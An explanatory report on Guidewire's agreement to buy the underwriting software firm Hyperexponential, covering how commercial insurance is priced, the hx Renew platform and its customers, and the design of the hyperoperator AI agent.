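# Guidewire's agreement to buy the AI underwriting firm Hyperexponential

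## The deal in brief, and how commercial insurance is priced

On October 27, 2026, the insurance software company Guidewire agreed to buy the London firm Hyperexponential for $1.7 billion in cash, plus up to $400 million if Hyperexponential meets revenue targets. Insurance Journal's *Guidewire to Buy UK Insurance AI Firm hyperexponential* (2026) reported the deal the same day. Guidewire sells software that property and casualty insurers (those that cover buildings, vehicles, goods and legal liability) use to manage their policies, bills and claims. More than 570 insurers in 44 countries use it, according to Claims Journal's *Guidewire Buying UK Insurance AI Firm Hyperexponential* (2026). Hyperexponential sells software that commercial insurers use to assess and price risks, increasingly with the help of AI.

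### From the broker's email to the policy

Suppose a company wants a year of fire cover for its warehouse. It goes to a broker, who acts for the buyer and usually earns a percentage of the premium, the price of the policy. The broker prepares a submission, the set of documents used to request a quote from an insurer. It gives the building's location and age, whether it has sprinklers, what is stored there, and how much the building and its contents would cost to replace. Underwriters also need a description of the client's business and at least five years of loss records from its insurers, according to Rough Notes' *Creating high-quality commercial...*, a guide to writing submissions.

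The insurer starts with a clerical check called clearance. Someone looks up whether the warehouse company is already a customer and whether another broker has already brought in the same business. *Submission general steps*, a page of documentation for Guidewire's policy software PolicyCenter, places this check before any question about the risk itself. Without it, an insurer could quote two brokers different prices for the same building.

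An underwriter then decides whether to insure the warehouse, on what terms and at what price. The first step is to check whether the warehouse fits the insurer's appetite, meaning the kinds of risk it wants to insure. An insurer might accept warehouses full of furniture but refuse those full of lithium batteries. It might also refuse an otherwise acceptable warehouse because it already covers too many buildings on the same flood plain. Some insurers check appetite very early. A workflow chart from Amerisafe, an American workers' compensation insurer, shows the appetite rules running while the agent is still filling in a draft.

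If the warehouse fits, the underwriter prices it with a rating model, or rater, which is a set of formulas and tables that turns facts about a risk into a price. Actuaries build these models for whole classes of risk, using past claims to estimate how often buildings of a given kind burn and how much the fires cost. The underwriter applies those estimates to the warehouse and adjusts the price for anything the formulas miss, such as a careless tenant or a fire station that has just closed.

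Each underwriter has an authority limit, a size or type of risk beyond which someone else must approve. An underwriter who can accept buildings worth up to $5 million has to refer a $12 million warehouse to a senior colleague. Insurers also give authority to outsiders. Salesforce's *Get to Know the Commercial Insurance Industry* explains that a managing general agent resembles a broker but can underwrite and commit the insurers it represents. An insurer can also set an authority limit for a computer program.

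The insurer then sends the quote. PolicyCenter offers a quick quote, which takes less information and does not commit the insurer, and a full quote, which the insurer can bind, meaning commit to the cover. If the broker comes back with a cheaper offer from a competitor, the underwriter may rework the quote several times. The insurer then issues the policy unless it declines, the applicant goes elsewhere, or someone withdraws the submission because it contains a mistake.

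Much of this still happens by email. McKinsey's *The future underwriting operating system* describes underwriters who read broker emails, pull facts out of attachments, chase missing details and move each case along by hand over days or weeks. McKinsey wants insurers to sort cases into three groups. Simple risks would get straight-through processing, which turns a submission into a quote or policy without anyone intervening. Software would prepare moderately complex cases for an underwriter's quick review, and experts would handle the hard ones.

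AI agents would do much of the preparation. These are programs built on language models that carry out a task in several steps, using other software as tools. Underwriting is called agentic when agents do much of the work and people review or direct it. McKinsey's forecast is harder to accept than its description of the present, because the firm sells advice to insurers and the forecast helps promote that business.

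### What the premium has to cover

As a made-up example, suppose the warehouse has a 2% chance each year of a fire that costs $1 million, and suffers no other losses. The expected loss is 2% of $1 million, or $20,000 a year.

An insurer that charged $20,000 would, on average, take in just enough to pay the claims. It would have nothing left for the broker's commission, salaries, taxes or profit. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for trainee actuaries, set out the full bill: the premium has to equal losses, plus the cost of handling claims, plus underwriting expenses, plus underwriting profit. Leave claims handling out as a separate item, and let the insurer need 35% of the premium for expenses and 5% for profit. The premium P then appears on both sides:

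P = 20,000 + 0.35P + 0.05P

0.60P = 20,000

P = 20,000 / 0.60 = 33,333

So the warehouse should pay about $33,300. Of that, $20,000 covers expected claims, roughly $11,700 covers expenses and $1,700 is profit. Charging $28,000, which is the expected loss plus 40%, would be too little, because expenses would take 35% of it and leave $18,200 to pay claims that average $20,000.

The flat 35% is a simplification, because commission rises with the premium but issuing a policy costs about the same for a large building as for a small one. Werner and Modlin show that an insurer that treats every expense as a percentage of premium charges too little for small policies and too much for large ones. The formula in *Premium Foundations*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, therefore puts fixed costs in the numerator with the losses and keeps only the costs that vary with premium in the denominator.

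Insurers judge the outcome with two ratios. The loss ratio is claims as a share of premium, here an expected $20,000 / $33,333, or 60%. The combined ratio also includes expenses, and here it is 95%. An insurer with a combined ratio above 100% has made an underwriting loss, but it may still make a profit overall by investing the money it holds.

Neither ratio means much for a single warehouse in a single year, because the loss ratio will be 0% if there is no fire and 3,000% if the warehouse burns down. An insurer with 1,000 such warehouses collects $33.3 million and expects 20 fires. With 22 fires, its loss ratio is 66% and its combined ratio is 101%. If fires are independent, 22 or more will occur in a little over one year in three, even if every policy is priced correctly. One year's loss ratio is therefore weak evidence about how well an insurer prices, or about any software it uses to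 do so.

A wrong estimate does more lasting damage. If the true chance of a fire is 3%, the correct premium is $50,000. An insurer that keeps charging $33,333 has an expected loss ratio of 90% and a combined ratio of 125% every year.

Insurers report premiums in more than one way. Written premium is the total premium on policies issued in a period, and gross written premium is that total before the insurer pays for reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for themselves. Earned premium is the part that pays for cover the insurer has already provided. If the warehouse policy starts on October 1, the whole $33,333 is written premium that year, but the insurer has earned only about $8,300 of it by December 31. Loss ratios normally use earned premium. Gross written premium measures how much business an insurer does, and an insurer can raise it by charging too little in order to sell more policies.

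### Why a car is easier than a warehouse

The arithmetic took the 2% as given. For private cars, an insurer can estimate such a figure from its own records because it covers many similar vehicles whose accidents are largely independent. *Premium Foundations* treats formula pricing as sufficient there. According to the same chapter, the actuary's figure (the technical price) is only one input to the price that the market sets in other markets.

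Part of the trouble is a shortage of data. Even a small or midsized car or home insurer may hold millions of policyholder records, while insurers of doctors' malpractice liability often have sparse and volatile data, according to *Medical professional liability ratemaking*, by the actuarial consultancy Milliman. In Milliman's example, an insurer covers 10 medical specialties in 50 territories. Setting a separate rate for each combination would require 500 rates, many of them based on very few claims. Specialty insurers, which cover unusual or complex risks such as ships, satellites and cyberattacks, face this problem constantly.

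The warehouse's own history does not help much either. Suppose the broker sends five years of records showing no fires. A building with a 2% yearly chance of fire has about a 90% chance of such a record, and a building with a 3% yearly chance has about an 86% chance. The clean record therefore barely distinguishes the two, even though the second building's premium should be 50% higher.

Insurers get around this by pooling similar businesses into classes and charging a class rate. That works for the class as a whole but can be a poor way to price any single member, as IRMI's *The Evolution of Commercial Insurance Pricing* points out, because two warehouses in the same class can differ in ways that greatly affect their fire risk. Werner and Modlin describe how insurers usually correct for this. An insurer can adjust the class rate for the client's own claims history or for particular features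 of the risk, and for a large commercial client it can calculate a premium unique to that client. Insurers price a corner shop much as they price a car, but they give far more weight to the client's own history when pricing a multinational with hundreds of sites and plenty of claims.

Underwriters also bargain over the price. Suppose a competitor offers $30,000 for the warehouse and the underwriter matches it to keep the client. The expected loss ratio rises to about 67% and, with expenses still at 35%, the combined ratio rises to almost 102%. The 10% discount has turned the expected profit into a small loss. This can be sensible. *Actuarial Review of Commercial General Insurance* (2021), a working paper, notes that insurers sometimes sell medical cover at a loss because it helps them sell the same client other policies. But the insurer needs a technical price to compare with the price charged,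 so that it knows it is giving a discount and how large the discount is.

### Where the policy lives and where the price gets decided

Once the insurer issues the policy, the details go into its core system, the software that holds its policies, bills and claims. Guidewire's business is selling this software. The core system records how much the warehouse company owes ($33,333), when the cover ends and whether anyone has made a claim.

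It may have no record of the 2%. Insurers have often calculated prices outside the core system, and how separate the two are depends on the kind of insurance. Actuarial Review's *Live Pricing* describes the traditional arrangement, largely with car and home insurers in mind. The pricing team builds its models in its own analytical software and hands them to the IT department, which programs them into a rating engine tied to the core system. The handover is slow and prone to error, and the actuaries sometimes have to simplify a model so that the engine can run it. But the engine applies fixed rules and formulas, so the same inputs always give the same result.

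Actuaries and underwriters at commercial and specialty insurers often priced risks in cumbersome Excel models and old software, according to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Spreadsheets suit unusual risks because an underwriter can add a line for, say, lithium batteries in a warehouse without asking anyone. But if an actuary later revises the chance of fire in such a warehouse to 3%, someone has to update every copy of the workbook. The insurer also cannot easily check which assumptions produced last year's prices.

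Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Hyperexponential, has an interest in emphasizing this. So does Hyperexponential, which commissioned a survey of specialty and commercial insurers. In Hyperexponential's *The price is not right* (2023), 89% of British respondents and 78% of American ones thought their pricing technology needed improvement. Few people would call any workplace software perfect, so the figures show dissatisfaction but not how much money it costs.

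The purchase would put a pricing tool and a core system under one owner. Snape (2026), in *Faster quotes, faster declines?*, expects that bringing the two closer together could change what happens to a broker's submission before an underwriter sees it.

### The financial terms

Software companies that sell subscriptions report annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of their subscriptions and other recurring contracts at a given date. A $600,000-a-year contract signed on the last day of a quarter adds $600,000 to ARR at once, although the company has earned almost nothing from it yet. Guidewire's ARR had reached $1.26 billion by its results of early December 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Guidewire Q1 2027* (2026). ARR growth is organic when it comes from a company's own sales and inorganic when it comes from an acquisition. Guidewire expects Hyperexponential to add at least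 6.5 percentage points of inorganic ARR growth in fiscal 2027 (August 1, 2026 to July 31, 2027) and at least 1.5 points of organic growth from fiscal 2028, according to secwatch.observer's *Guidewire to acquire hyperexponential for $1.7B cash, up to $400M contingent* (2026), an automated summary of Guidewire's regulatory filing. The later growth counts as organic because Hyperexponential's existing contracts will already be in Guidewire's total by then, so only new sales will add to it. Guidewire will pay up to $400 million more, known as contingent consideration, only if Hyperexponential meets recurring revenue targets after the deal closes, according to EconoTimes' *Guidewire Agrees to Buy hyperexponential for Up to $2.1 Billion* (2026). Hyperexponential's sellers therefore bear part of the risk that its growth falls short.

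## 2017 to 2024: Hyperexponential replaces pricing spreadsheets

Amrit Santhirasenan and Michael Johnson started Hyperexponential in London in 2017. Both were qualified actuaries and software engineers who had spent more than a decade at insurers. In an announcement by Highland Europe (2021), the company's first major investor, Santhirasenan said they founded it because they could not find the software they wanted in those jobs. He complained that commercial insurers had to use tools built for other kinds of financial business.

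Santhirasenan had led pricing and analytics at Tokio Marine Kiln, according to FinTech Global. Tokio Marine Kiln is a managing agent in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, which means it runs investor-backed syndicates that insure large and unusual risks. At the new company he began as the first front-end engineer, programming the part of the software that users see. In Actuarial Post's *A New Series of Lights Camera Actuary*, he said his biggest challenge was the long wait between a first meeting and a signed contract, because most insurers were not used to modern software.

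In 2019 Lloyd's chose the company and 12 other teams from more than 130 applicants for the Lloyd's Lab, a ten-week accelerator where young companies test their products with insurers in the market. Hyperexponential built a pricing model for one of its mentors in 32 hours, ten times faster than the industry average, according to Lloyd's *Hyperexponential (hx)*. That would put the average at 320 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work for one person. Lloyd's does not explain where the average comes from or how complicated the model was.

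### The money, and Andreessen Horowitz's argument

Highland Europe invested $18 million in Hyperexponential in June 2021. In Highland Europe's *Amrit Santhirasenan*, partner Laurence Garrett remembers a 20-person firm in Peckham, south London, that already had several offers from other investors. By the time the investment was announced, the company had 30 employees and was profitable, though it had never hired dedicated salespeople.

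Hyperexponential raised its next round, a $73 million Series B, in January 2024. The venture capital firm Battery Ventures led it, and Andreessen Horowitz and Highland Europe joined. Hyperexponential announced that it was still profitable and that its sales had grown tenfold since the 2021 round, but it did not say how large they were. It planned to open a New York office and double its staff to more than 200. It did not urgently need the money. Santhirasenan said in Tech.eu's *Andreessen Horowitz backs insurtech startup hyperexponential in $73M round* (2024) that the company had more cash than it had ever raised and wanted investors who knew the markets it was entering.

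One of those investors was Marcus Ryu, the Battery partner behind the investment and a co-founder and former chief executive of Guidewire. He joined Hyperexponential's board almost three years before Guidewire agreed to buy the company.

Andreessen Horowitz explained its reasons the same month in *Investing in hyperexponential* (Strange, Schmidt and Rodriguez, 2024), which argued that spreadsheets and old software hold back the $7 trillion insurance industry, which depends on data. Insurers are slow to change prices when new data comes in, and they find machine learning hard to use. In the investors' view, no existing pricing tool gave actuaries a simple, modern place to write programs. They also reported that insurers estimate that poor pricing costs them more than 6% of premiums.

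Six percent of $7 trillion is $420 billion, but most of that has little to do with Hyperexponential. The $7 trillion is roughly what the world spends on all insurance, including life and health, and Hyperexponential served property and casualty insurers. In 2021 Santhirasenan had put commercial insurance at $700 billion, and six percent of that is $42 billion.

Even $42 billion is probably too high for the industry as a whole. If one insurer learns to spot the warehouses with a 3% yearly chance of fire and charges them more, some will move to a competitor that still charges for a 2% chance, so part of the first insurer's gain is the competitor's loss. The 6% is also the insurers' own estimate, and Strange and colleagues do not name the survey or study behind it. Still, a software company could earn a lot from solving a much smaller problem, since even 1% of $42 billion is $420 million a year.

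### How hx Renew works

Hyperexponential's first product was hx Renew, a web-based platform on which insurers build rating models and use them to quote.

An actuary starts by writing the model in Python, a widely used programming language. According to the training courses in Hyperexponential's *Partner Pathway*, the actuary lists the facts that the model needs about each risk, imports tables of figures (such as the chance of fire for each type of building) and writes the formula that combines them. Much of the model can come from reusable parts. If 20 models need the same adjustment for inflation, the actuary can write it once and have every model call it. With spreadsheets, people tend to copy the calculation into 20 workbooks, so a mistake has to be fixed 20 times. However, a mistake in a shared part affects all 20 models at once.

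Many actuaries first have to learn Python. In Hyperexponential's poll of actuaries from 15 companies, the most used language was Visual Basic, which is built into Excel, followed by Python. The company reports in *Is Python the right programming language for Insurance?* that actuaries can build simple practice models after a few days of training.

The underwriter doesn't have to see the Python, because the platform presents the model as a web form with boxes for the warehouse's value, location and sprinklers. It can fill in some of the boxes from other systems. According to Hyperexponential's *The pricing and underwriting platform for complex risk*, insurers can also build authority limits into the form, so that a senior colleague looks at the quote for a $12 million warehouse before it goes out.

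Convex, a specialty insurer and Hyperexponential's longest-standing customer, took this further for aircraft. Its brokers agreed to send their data in a set template, which the platform loads automatically. The underwriter then gets a message with a link to the risk and can ask a colleague for approval with a click. This cut the time between a broker's proposal and a policy from days to hours, according to Hyperexponential's *Convex streamlines workflows and enhances data-driven decision making with hx Renew*. Some of that gain must have come from the template, since clean data from the broker would speed up almost any pricing tool.

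Underwriters often type a broker's figures into a pricing spreadsheet by hand, and a slip can replace a formula with a number. An insurer can eliminate this retyping and still keep Excel. The software company Send makes a program, called a workbench, in which underwriters manage their submissions, and it can connect to either Excel or Hyperexponential. Send's *Rating Service* explains that, with Excel, the workbench writes the facts about a risk into the workbook, lets the formulas recalculate and reads the premium back.

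The two approaches differ more in the records they leave after a quote. hx Renew keeps a record of each policy it prices. According to Send's *HyperExponential (Hx) Integration*, the data returned to the workbench includes both the technical price and the achieved price, which is what the underwriter charged. If the underwriter charges $30,000 for the warehouse priced at $33,333, the insurer has both figures in a database, and an actuary can later add up the discounts on every warehouse. At renewal, the platform can copy last year's details into the new quote. An insurer that uses workbooks has the same figures, but someone has to open each file and copy them out. Many insurers spend up to three weeks a quarter collecting data by hand, according to Hyperexponential's *hx Renew for actuaries*.

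Insurers have had to choose between pricing workbooks, which are quick to edit but hard to control, and rating engines, which the IT department has to reprogram when a model changes. Hyperexponential promises models that are as quick to edit as a spreadsheet and as controlled as a rating engine. The actuary edits the model in a test area, runs automatic checks and publishes it to the underwriters in a couple of clicks. The platform numbers each version and logs the changes. Under Send's usual settings, a quote uses the version in force on the date the cover starts, and underwriters cannot price with an unpublished draft. The IT department still oversees the system and has to help connect it to the insurer's other software, but it does not have to rewrite the model for every change.

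Disciplined users can track versions in Excel too. Milliman's *UK actuarial spreadsheet usage survey 2018* mentions tabs where users log their changes by hand, but warns that such controls are cumbersome and can fall out of use.

Hyperexponential concedes more to Excel than its marketing usually suggests. In *Excel vs Python for insurance actuarial analysis*, it recommends spreadsheets for one-off studies and for specialized insurance with few past claims, where actuaries rely on judgment and colleagues need to follow the formulas. It considers Python's advantages decisive once an insurer has more than 5 million policies or needs certain statistical methods. Specialty insurers have few past claims and rarely have close to 5 million policies, so Excel can probably handle the calculations well enough for many of Hyperexponential's customers. Their better reasons to switch are version control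 and the record of past quotes.

### The warehouse in Python

The function below prices the warehouse's fire cover. It is an illustration, not Hyperexponential's code.

```python
# Illustration only: not Hyperexponential's code
EXPENSES = 0.35   # share of the premium
PROFIT = 0.05     # share of the premium

def technical_price(fire_chance, fire_cost):
    expected_loss = fire_chance * fire_cost
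    return expected_loss / (1 - EXPENSES - PROFIT)
```

Given a 2% chance of a $1 million fire, Hyperexponential's software returns $33,333, the same answer a formula in one spreadsheet cell would give. If the 2% is wrong, both answers will be wrong by the same amount.

Now suppose the actuary decides that sprinklers cut expected fire losses by 30%. The function needs one more fact about the building and two more lines:

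```python
def technical_price(fire_chance, fire_cost, sprinklers):
    expected_loss = fire_chance * fire_cost
    if sprinklers:
        expected_loss = expected_loss * 0.70
    return expected_loss / (1 - EXPENSES - PROFIT)
```

With sprinklers, the warehouse's price falls to $23,333, but without them it should still be $33,333. A regression test can check that by rerunning old cases after a change and flagging any price that moved when it shouldn't have. Hyperexponential says few teams run regression tests in Excel because they are so painful to set up.

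The new function would pass the test, and the insurer would still lose money by using it. This becomes clear when the actuary reprices several policies together. The three in this table are invented:

| Warehouse | Cost of a fire | Sprinklers | Version 1: no discount | Version 2: discount only | Version 3: discount and higher base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | Yes | $33,333 | $23,333 | $27,451 |
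| B | $3 million | No | $100,000 | $100,000 | $117,647 |
| C | $2 million | Yes | $66,667 | $46,667 | $54,902 |
| Total | $6 million | | $200,000 | $170,000 | $200,000 |

The 2% was an average for all warehouses, including those that already had sprinklers. If these three are a typical mix, the insurer should still expect claims of 2% of $6 million, or $120,000 a year, because changing the formula doesn't change the risk of fire. But the actuary has given the safer buildings a discount without charging the more dangerous ones extra, so Version 2 brings in only $170,000. The expected loss ratio rises from 60% to 71% and, with expenses at 35% of premium, the combined ratio rises from 95% to 106%.

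Version 3 corrects this by raising the chance of fire for a warehouse without sprinklers from 2% to about 2.35%, which brings the total back to $200,000. Compared with Version 1, A and C pay about 18% less and B pays about 18% more.

Actuaries call these changes to individual prices dislocation. Here the changes suggest that the insurer may lose B, which pays half the premium under Version 1. Repricing also changes how past deals look. Suppose B's underwriter had agreed to charge $95,000. That was 95% of the technical price under Version 1, a modest discount, but it is only 81% under Version 3. This percentage is a common measure of rate adequacy, meaning whether the insurer charges enough for the risk.

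An insurer can reprice three policies by hand, but it may never reprice thousands that are each in their own workbook. hx Renew stores the details of each policy in a database and can run them all through the new version, provided the details include the facts that version needs. If Version 1 didn't record whether a building had sprinklers, someone has to go back to the brokers' submissions to check.

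Hyperexponential later made this a separate feature, first offered to selected customers. One of them repriced 1,000 policies in under a minute, a job that had taken more than two and a half hours, according to Hyperexponential's *Introducing Batch Rating*. The time saved matters much more to an actuary who wants to try ten different sprinkler discounts before choosing one than to an insurer that reprices once a year.

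### What Aviva, Conduit Re and Antares reported

Aviva is one of Britain's largest insurers. Its Global Corporate and Specialty division covers businesses with complex needs or a turnover above £250 million. The division had 20 separate rating tools in Excel, and its actuaries spent too much time fixing bugs in them. Underwriters needed 20 to 30 minutes just to open the software and download the data.

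Hyperexponential's press release *Pricing decision intelligence platform hx Renew cuts build time by 75%* (2023), written as an announcement by Aviva's team, reported that the switch had let the division build 20 models in nine months. It had also cut the time underwriters took to create a policy from over an hour to under 10 minutes.

Hyperexponential's longer case study, *20 models in 9 months*, gives slightly weaker figures. It puts the old time at "up to one hour" and limits the 75% cut in model-building time to "certain models". The saving is still large, and Aviva's head of pricing, Shyam Bhayani, confirmed on the record that the team finished the 20 models on schedule. But 20 to 30 of the roughly 50 minutes saved on each policy had been spent waiting for Excel and the data, and any tool that loaded quickly might have saved those. The 20 models were also largely improved versions of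 ones Aviva already had in Excel, so the nine months are better evidence of how fast a team can move existing models to hx Renew than of how fast it can build new ones.

Conduit Re, a Bermuda reinsurer, launched with hx Renew at the end of 2020, so it has no earlier pricing system to compare with the platform. In September 2023 it was pricing about 85% of its business on hx Renew, according to a figure that Insurance Journal attributed to Hyperexponential. Neither company explained whether this meant 85% of policies or of premium.

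Either way, Conduit Re had come to depend on the platform for most of its pricing, which is stronger evidence than praise from a customer that has only tried it. According to Hyperexponential's *Conduit Re unlocks data-driven rating decisions and workflow efficiencies with hx Renew*, Conduit Re's staff also said that they compared price changes across types of business and that auditors could see the history of every model. Both would be hard to manage with separate spreadsheets. The 85% figure measures how much Conduit Re used the platform, though, and doesn't show whether it priced that business well.

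Hyperexponential's *Antares cut model build time by 75% and eliminated underwriting admin burden* dates from June 2023 and covers only the first 100 days that Antares, an insurer in the Lloyd's market, used the software. Antares had hx Renew running within 5 days and released its first model within 32. It had trained four people and planned to build eight models in the following seven months. The case study does not explain how the 75% was measured, and most of the models were still only planned after 100 days. George Murphy, a pricing manager at Antares, made the more specific and more believable claim that changes to a model used to take two to four weeks and now took less than one.

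Hyperexponential published all three cases and chose which customers to feature. An insurer that gave up on the software halfway through, or whose underwriters went back to Excel, would be unlikely to appear. The cases measure speed and use, and none reports a loss ratio. An insurer that estimates a 2% chance of fire when the true chance is 3% will still charge too little, even if the software cuts the time to produce a quote from an hour to 10 minutes. Testing whether hx Renew made prices more accurate would require comparing its users' claims with those of similar insurers that kept their spreadsheets, over enough years for luck to even out. Hyperexponential's leaflet *Transform your pricing with hx Renew* advertised an improvement of 3 to 6 percentage points in combined ratios, but called this a target.

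## 2025 and 2026: from pricing tool to AI agents

With hx Renew, an insurer could price insurance for a warehouse once an underwriter had the facts and decided that the risk was worth pricing. In 2025 and 2026 Hyperexponential built software for the work before and after pricing. The software reads the broker's documents, picks out the submissions worth pursuing and shows how a new policy affects the total of all the policies the insurer has written. In July 2026 the company introduced hyperoperator, an AI agent that takes a submission through these steps in turn.

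### The first AI tools and Portfolio Intelligence

Hyperexponential launched its first AI tools in March 2025. *hyperexponential launches suite of AI-powered capabilities* (Jain, 2025) describes two of them. One extracted facts from documents and matched them to the input fields in a rating model, for the underwriter to confirm. The other suggested code to actuaries as they wrote their models. Santhirasenan said that models that once took weeks or months to build could now take minutes. That is plausible for the programming, but not for estimating risks such as the chance of fire.

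Three specialist agents followed, which Hyperexponential's senior director of AI, Ben-David, describes in *Why verticalized AI agents won't work in insurance*. The Ingestion Agent turns a submission's documents into structured data, which can take as little as five minutes instead of hours for complex types of insurance. The Actuarial Agent writes rating models from plain-language instructions or an insurer's existing Excel raters, up to ten times faster than before. The Underwriting Agent analyzes a submission and prepares a quote with the insurer's own rating model. These speeds are best cases, and Ben-David gives no averages.

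In July 2025 Hyperexponential also announced Portfolio Intelligence, which uses the stored details of each quote to show how the whole book is changing. Noel Sequeira, the chief product officer, explained in Insurance Times' *'[This] is a massive new product area for us'* (2025) that an actuary who spots a trend can draft a price change, simulate its effect on the book and publish it to the underwriters. The actuary could catch a mistake like the sprinkler discount in Version 2 before any underwriter used it in a quote.

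Hyperexponential's Jamie Wilson told Willard (2025), in *hx unveils Portfolio Intelligence*, that insurers could already produce such reports, but only after building a lot of their own infrastructure. Wilson also thought that, before filing new rates with regulators, American insurers that have to do so could use Portfolio Intelligence to see which clients' prices would jump.

Hyperexponential advertises that its *Portfolio & Profitability Management* updates loss ratios and combined ratios with every quote and sale. For new policies, these ratios have to be forecasts because there are no claims yet. The live figures can quickly show that underwriters are giving bigger discounts, but they can't show that the forecasting model is wrong until the claims arrive.

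Hyperexponential announced Portfolio Intelligence before it was ready for most customers. Invited testers got the first feature, batch rating, at the end of July, and in August Willard still expected the product to be released later that year. A year later, the company also announced hyperoperator before it was generally available.

### Triage, Aviva and Banyan Risk

Hyperexponential (2025) announced Triage on September 17, 2025, at its first American conference. Triage reads incoming submissions and ranks them by how well they fit the insurer's appetite instead of by arrival time. It shares its data with the rating models, so an underwriter can give the broker a provisional price within minutes and doesn't have to retype anything for the final quote.

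The order matters because many commercial insurers insure only a small share of the risks that brokers send them, according to Hyperexponential's *Underwriting workbench guide*. Suppose an underwriter receives 100 submissions a week and has time to price 40, and 20 of the 100 are worth having. Working in order of arrival, the underwriter would reach about 8 of those 20. A perfect ranking would put all 20 within the first 40. A real ranking will probably fall in between, depending on how well the insurer has written down which risks it wants.

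The platform can also decline submissions automatically, according to Hyperexponential's *Underwriting Automation & Operations Platform*. If it wrongly declines a good warehouse, the mistake is hard to notice because the owner buys cover elsewhere, whereas accepting a bad one may eventually lead to a claim. To find wrongly declined submissions, the insurer would need underwriters to review a sample of those it turned away.

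In July 2025 Hyperexponential announced that Aviva would lead a six-month test of the Actuarial Agent. In December Aviva took the full range of tools, including Triage, according to Hyperexponential's *hx expands partnership with Aviva* (2025). Aviva probably found the agent useful, since it went on to take the other tools. By December it had 23 models live on the platform (Aviva, 2025), only three more than the 20 it had finished in 2023. An agent that writes new models ten times faster would therefore help Aviva mainly if it also sped up changes to existing ones.

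On March 26, 2026, Hyperexponential (2026) announced that Banyan Risk would use the Ingestion, Underwriting and Actuarial Agents together. Banyan is a managing general agent based in Bermuda, with subsidiaries in the United States, Canada and Britain. Hyperexponential called it the first managing general agent to deploy all three. The platform would connect to Banyan's policy administration system and data warehouse so that underwriters could work in one place.

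Banyan was expanding quickly into new countries and types of insurance, which made it an easier customer than an old insurer with hundreds of spreadsheets to convert. It also underwrites for other insurers, who would want to see that it keeps to the limits they set. The announcement described what Banyan planned to do with the agents but gave no results.

### The parts of hyperoperator

Hyperexponential introduced an agent called hyperoperator on July 8, 2026, at its annual London conference. The company's earlier agents each did one job, and an underwriter or actuary had to move the work from one to the next. Hyperoperator decides which job comes next, gives it to a specialist agent or a calculation engine, and collects the result.

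Wilson's *Meet hyperoperator* describes a system in which some parts are language models and others follow fixed rules. The language models can process a badly written email but may interpret it differently on a second try.

| Part | What it does | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| hyperoperator | Chooses the next step from those the insurer permits, and hands out tasks | Language model |
| Specialist agents | Read documents, research risks and help build rating models | Language models |
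| Workflow Builder | Sets the stages, the permitted next steps and the points where a person must decide | Fixed rules |
| Calculation engines | Apply the pricing, appetite, referral and authority rules | Fixed rules |
| Portfolio Intelligence | Supplies data on the whole book, alongside guidelines and notes on past decisions | Stored records and calculations |

In Workflow Builder, the insurer lays out the path a submission may take. The software then tells the agent where a case stands, what it may do next and where it has to wait for a person, according to Hyperexponential's *Underwriting Workflow Automation*. An insurer could, for example, prevent the agent from pricing any warehouse that hasn't passed clearance. The path can also split and rejoin, so that an engineer inspects the sprinklers while an underwriter assesses the flood risk.

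The calculation engines grew out of the rating models in hx Renew. According to Hyperexponential's *Insurance Rating & Calculation Engine*, insurers can now also write their appetite and authority rules in Python, and the agents must use the current approved version. A language model may have written some of those rules, because the Actuarial Agent produces Python. Once an actuary has approved and released the code, it gives the same answer for the same inputs. The actuary's review and the regression tests therefore matter more than they did when a colleague wrote every line.

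In *Going all the way*, an essay published on the day of the launch, Santhirasenan writes that Hyperexponential runs on the same leading language models as everyone else and switches between them. He thinks the models are largely interchangeable and that the software around them determines how well an agent works. He cites LangChain, a maker of tools for building agents, which raised a coding agent's benchmark score from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing only the surrounding software.

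Santhirasenan's other example is Vercel, a web software company that cut its internal agent's tools from 15 to 2 and saw the agent's accuracy rise from 80% to 100%. This shows that the surrounding software matters, but it helps his case less because it also suggests that a good model may need fewer special tools than Hyperexponential sells. Neither agent did underwriting. Santhirasenan also says that new models are improving slowly, or not at all, on his clients' own tasks, but he publishes no scores to support this.

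The essay also criticizes products that combine policy administration with underwriting tools. Santhirasenan promised that Hyperexponential would not expand into billing, fraud detection or claims intake. Less than four months later, the company agreed to join Guidewire, which sells billing and claims software. The deal is compatible with these positions if Guidewire keeps the underwriting product separate, but that would limit how closely it can integrate the products.

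### From a forwarded email to a file

Suppose a broker emails a submission for a furniture warehouse with sprinklers, where a fire would cost $1 million. The steps in this invented example follow Wilson's description.

The underwriter forwards the email to hyperoperator. The Ingestion Agent reads the attachments and fills in the facts the rating model needs, such as the location, the sprinklers and the five years of losses. The workflow permits only clearance at this point, which is a check for other submissions for the same warehouse, and the agent finds none. A calculation engine then applies the appetite rules, which the furniture warehouse meets. Portfolio Intelligence adds the number of buildings the insurer already covers on the same flood plain.

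A specialist agent can also research the business and compare the submission with outside data. Next, hyperoperator sends the facts to the pricing engine. The engine uses Version 3 of the warehouse model, which has the sprinkler discount and the higher base rate, and returns a technical price of $27,451. Another rule confirms that the building's value is within the underwriter's $5 million authority limit, so no senior colleague needs to give approval.

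The underwriter receives a file with the facts, the price, the result of the appetite check and anything unusual. The underwriter still makes the decision and may know, for instance, that the tenant has a poor safety record that no document mentioned. If the file is good, that judgment might take a few minutes. An underwriter who has to reopen every attachment to check that the agent read it correctly will save much less time.

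### Why the arithmetic stays with fixed rules

Ben-David argues that language models make too many mistakes to do the pricing themselves. He cites FAITH, a test on financial tables in which leading models got 10% to 20% of multi-step calculations wrong. That argument weakens with each new generation of models, and a language model can use a calculator.

Repeatability is a better reason. Given the same facts and model version, the engine will return $27,451 today and in five years. If a client complains or a regulator asks, the insurer can rerun the calculation and show where each dollar came from. A language model asked for a price might give $27,000 one day and $29,000 the next, with a convincing explanation each time.

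Insurers must be able to answer such questions. The *Underwriting workbench guide* cites a bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of American state regulators, that calls for insurers to keep an inventory of their models. It also cites British rules that hold senior managers accountable. The guide recommends logging every decision, recording each time a person overrules the software, and keeping enough detail to replay a decision later.

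Fixed rules don't protect the insurer from wrong facts. Suppose the warehouse has no sprinklers, but the broker's email mentions a plan to install them next year, and the Ingestion Agent records them as present. The correct price under Version 3 is $39,216, but the engine returns $27,451, which is 30% too low. At that price, the expected combined ratio is about 121%. An auditor who reruns the engine will get $27,451 again, because the arithmetic was right.

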